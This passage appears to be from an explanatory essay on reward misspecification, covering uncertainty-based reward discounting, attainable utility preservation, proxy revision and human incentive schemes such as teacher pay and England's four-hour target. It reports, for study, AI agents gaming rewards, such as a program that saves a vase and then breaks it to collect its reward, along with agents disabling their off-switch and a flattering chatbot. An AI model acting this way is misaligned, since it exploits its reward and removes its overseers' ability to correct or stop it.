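The designer must also choose r without seeing the true reward. Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result. As with rules for stopping training early, the guarantee fails if the designer is too optimistic about the proxy.

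### Discounting rewards that people disagree about

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* uses disagreement as a warning. The program keeps five separate estimates of each action's value and also receives ratings from three annotators. It averages the five estimates, then divides by

1 + λ(ασ_m + βσ_h),

where σ_m is the spread of the program's own estimates, σ_h is the spread of the annotators' ratings, and λ, α and β are weights. With the paper's settings, the divisor is one plus the two spreads. An action valued at 10 with a total spread of 1.5 then scores 4, and loses to an action valued at 6 with a spread of 0.2, which scores 5.

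The main test was a 10-by-10 grid where reaching a goal earns 10 points, each step loses 0.1, and three traps appear to be worth 4 points each but are harmful. In the last 100 rounds of training, an ordinary program visited traps about 4,290 times and the cautious one 274 times, or 93.6 percent fewer. In a smaller grid, discounting only for the program's own disagreement left 4 trap visits, discounting only for the annotators' disagreement left 9, and discounting for both left almost none. Measuring both kinds of disagreement without discounting hardly helped.

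These results are weaker than they look. The annotators were simulated, and one of them gave much noisier ratings at the traps than elsewhere, so the experiment's design revealed which places to avoid. The cautious program averaged only 1.2 points a round in the large grid, where the shortest route to the goal is worth about 8, so it seems to have avoided the traps without reliably reaching the goal. In the smaller grid, the paper reports a gap of 3.2 between observed and true returns, but the average returns it gives, 9.1 and −4.0, differ by 13.1.

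The method assumes that rewards are most likely to be wrong where estimates disagree. That may be true in unfamiliar situations, but it isn't for the hospital software trained to predict cost, because everyone could agree on the cost and still be measuring the wrong thing.

### Keeping other goals attainable

A misspecified reward does less lasting damage if people can still correct it later. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) therefore proposes attainable utility preservation, which penalises a program for changing how well it could achieve other goals.

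The designer supplies a set of auxiliary goals. Before each action, the program estimates how well it could pursue each goal after taking the action and after doing nothing. It adds up the absolute differences between the two estimates, divides by the sum of the do-nothing estimates, multiplies by a weight λ, and subtracts the result from its ordinary reward.

Suppose a robot could score 8, 6 and 6 on three auxiliary goals if it did nothing, but 8, 2 and 4 if it pushed a crate into a corner where nobody could get it out. The differences add up to 6, which is 0.3 of the do-nothing total of 20. Multiplying this by a weight λ of 0.67 gives a penalty of about 0.2. The robot will walk round the crate if doing so reduces its reward by less than that.

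The auxiliary goals need not resemble what the designer wants. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and in one of their small grid games five were enough. Their explanation is that wedging a crate in a corner or breaking a vase interferes with many goals at once, probably including the one the designer intended.

The penalty covers increases as well as decreases in the program's ability to pursue goals, because disabling its off-switch would make it better able to pursue almost any goal. The comparison with doing nothing also has to start afresh at each step. In one game, the program earns a reward for saving a vase from falling off a conveyor belt. Versions that always compared the world with one in which the program had never acted saved the vase, collected the reward, and then put the vase back on the belt to break.

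The full method passed all five tests. A simpler version, which learned by trial and error without a model of its surroundings, still disabled the off-switch because it looked only one step ahead and the shutdown came later. Too large a penalty also prevents useful work. When λ was above 1, the program never reached its goal, because finishing ended the game and made every other goal unattainable.

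Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tried the method in SafeLife, a much larger game in which patterns of cells grow and die. The program had to build or remove certain patterns, and the side effect was damage to green cells, which did not affect its reward. This time a single automatically generated auxiliary goal was enough to reduce the damage.

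| Task | Side effects compared with ordinary training | Reward for the task |
|---|---|---|
| Building, in still surroundings | 28% | Higher |
| Building, with more green cells nearby | 63% | Lower |
| Building, while new cells keep appearing | 39% | 11% higher |
| Removing patterns | About 75% | Similar |

This protection is useful but uneven, and a strong enough penalty made the program stop moving. The method also protects only against harm that affects what the program could do later. For example, a chatbot's flattery could mislead a user without changing the chatbot's ability to pursue any other goal.

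### Revising the reward as results come in

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse both a fixed proxy and one that a person can revise. In the second case, the person checks the results at regular intervals and can keep the proxy, replace it or switch the program off.

The designer should reward whichever attributes currently add the most value for the resources they use. In the recommendation system described earlier, the squares of the four attributes can sum to at most 100. Raising an attribute from level s adds value at a rate of 1/(2s) per unit of that limit, so the designer should reward the lowest attributes first. Revenue and engagement start at 3, and diversity and well-being start at 6, so the designer should begin with revenue and engagement. If the program continues until those two reach 6, diversity and well-being will have fallen to about 3.7, and the designer should then reward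 them instead.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that repeated revision of this kind can guarantee steady improvement, but it demands a lot of the overseer:

- They must know which attributes matter most at the moment. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell themselves call community well-being "extremely challenging to measure". Audit tests can supply some of this knowledge.
- They must revise the proxy before the program has changed the world too much. OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering model within four days, whereas Wells Fargo took more than a decade to end its sales goals after the first warnings.
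- They must keep the power to revise the proxy or switch the program off, which is why it matters whether a program disables its off-switch.

The guarantee also assumes that the program doesn't waste resources. If the program might destroy any amount of diversity for a trivial gain in revenue, the safest choice in the model is to switch it off immediately.

Revision works better still if the program can hold everything outside the current proxy constant. The overseer can then reward the most and least valuable attributes together, so that the program shifts resources from the least valuable to the most valuable, and the process eventually reaches the best possible state. This adds a second difficult requirement, that the program leave alone things nobody has listed.

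### Judgement alongside formal measures

*Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1994) analyses bonuses that depend partly on an employer's judgement of the work. No court can enforce these bonuses, so a worker has to trust the employer to pay.

In their model, the employer keeps the promise only if breaking it would cost more in future profit than the bonus is worth. Suppose a tutoring company promises a tutor £3,000 for a year of good teaching. If losing her trust would cost the company £1,000 a year, then at an interest rate of 10 percent that trust is worth £10,000, and the company pays. Now suppose a better test appears. If the company lost her trust, it could pay her a bonus for test scores instead and lose only £200 a year. Her trust is then worth £2,000, so the company would gain by breaking its promise and keeping the £3,000. The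 tutor can foresee this, so she has no reason to work for the promised bonus.

A better formal measure can therefore destroy a working informal arrangement. But formal and informal incentives can also support each other. If a formal bonus provides part of the incentive, the discretionary bonus can be smaller, so the employer gains less by withholding it. Baker and his co-authors show that combining the two bonuses can be profitable even when neither would be profitable alone.

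Their model leaves out favouritism, because it assumes that employer and worker agree on how good the work was. Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren (2005), in *Principals as Agents*, compared American head teachers' ratings with pupils' progress. The heads were good at identifying their most and least effective teachers but much worse at telling those in the middle apart, and they systematically underrated men and teachers without tenure. Such judgement seems reliable enough to catch serious failures, but not to set small differences in pay.

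### Pay for percentile

Schools that pay for higher scores usually need tests that are comparable from year to year. Test writers keep them comparable by reusing questions or formats, which also makes coaching worthwhile. *Pay for Percentile* (Barlevy and Neal, 2012) proposes a bonus that doesn't need comparable tests.

Each pupil is compared with a group of pupils elsewhere who started the year at a similar level. Everyone takes the same test at the end of the year, and a teacher's bonus depends on the share of the comparison group that each of her pupils beats. If a pupil who began on 20 marks beats seven of the nine others in the group, the teacher earns seven ninths of the maximum for that pupil. A harder test lowers everybody's marks but leaves the ranking much the same, so the authorities can use new questions and formats every year. There is no pass mark, so a teacher has as much reason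 to help a pupil far below the usual standard as one just short of it.

Under the scheme, teachers can still coach pupils for the test if they can guess what it will contain, and they can still neglect subjects it doesn't cover. Teachers could also agree to put in less effort, since the total bonus doesn't depend on how much pupils learn overall. Large comparison groups drawn from many schools make such an agreement harder.

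Later trials had mixed results. *Pay by Design* (Loyalka, Sylvia and colleagues, 2019) compared three kinds of bonus in rural China. Pay for percentile raised mathematics scores by about 0.15 standard deviations, while bonuses for pupils' final scores or for their gains had no clear effect. *Designing Effective Teacher Performance Pay Programs* (Mbiti, Romero and Schipper, 2019) compared pay for percentile in Tanzania with a simpler bonus for getting pupils past several thresholds. Both raised scores for pupils of all starting levels, and the simpler bonus was more cost-effective. Having several thresholds probably helped, because most pupils were within reach of one.

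In rural Uganda, schools sometimes encourage weak pupils to leave before the final primary exams. *Educator Incentives and Educational Triage in Rural Primary Schools* (Gilligan, Karachiwalla and colleagues, 2018) found that pay for percentile did not raise mathematics scores overall. But 60 percent of pupils in schools with the scheme were still attending two years later, compared with 56 percent in other schools. This supports the argument that a reward should count every pupil. The three trials compared ways of paying teachers, so they provide little evidence on whether unfamiliar questions reduce coaching.

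### England's four-hour target

All these methods try to improve a reward or limit its effects, but sometimes even a crude reward is much better than none. In the 2000s the English government told hospitals that nearly all emergency patients must be admitted, transferred or discharged within four hours of arrival. The target was crude because it counted a 239-minute stay as a success and a 241-minute stay as a failure, however ill the patient was.

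Departures from emergency departments rose sharply just before the four-hour limit. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes patients waiting in ambulances outside hospitals until staff were confident of meeting the target, because the clock started only when a patient came in.

Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2018), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, nevertheless found that the target reduced deaths among affected patients by about 14 percent. They estimated how long patients would otherwise have waited by fitting a smooth curve to waiting times well away from the limit. On this estimate, the target shortened affected patients' waits by about 20 minutes. Doctors also ordered more treatment in the emergency department and admitted more people to hospital, some of whom they would otherwise have sent home.

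Gruber and his co-authors compared patients by how ill they were and hospitals by how crowded they were, and the pattern suggested that shorter waits, rather than the extra admissions, saved these lives. Had the admissions saved them, the target would have worked by accident. If shorter waits were the cause, the target worked because waiting is itself dangerous for some patients, and staff could usually shorten a wait only by treating or moving someone sooner.

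No English hospitals were exempt from the target, so the estimates depend on the assumption that waiting times and deaths would have followed smooth curves without it. A fall of 14 percent is large for a change of 20 minutes, so the exact figure deserves some caution. The study also compares the target only with having no target, so it doesn't show whether four hours was the best limit, or whether a rule giving more weight to the sickest patients would have saved more of them.
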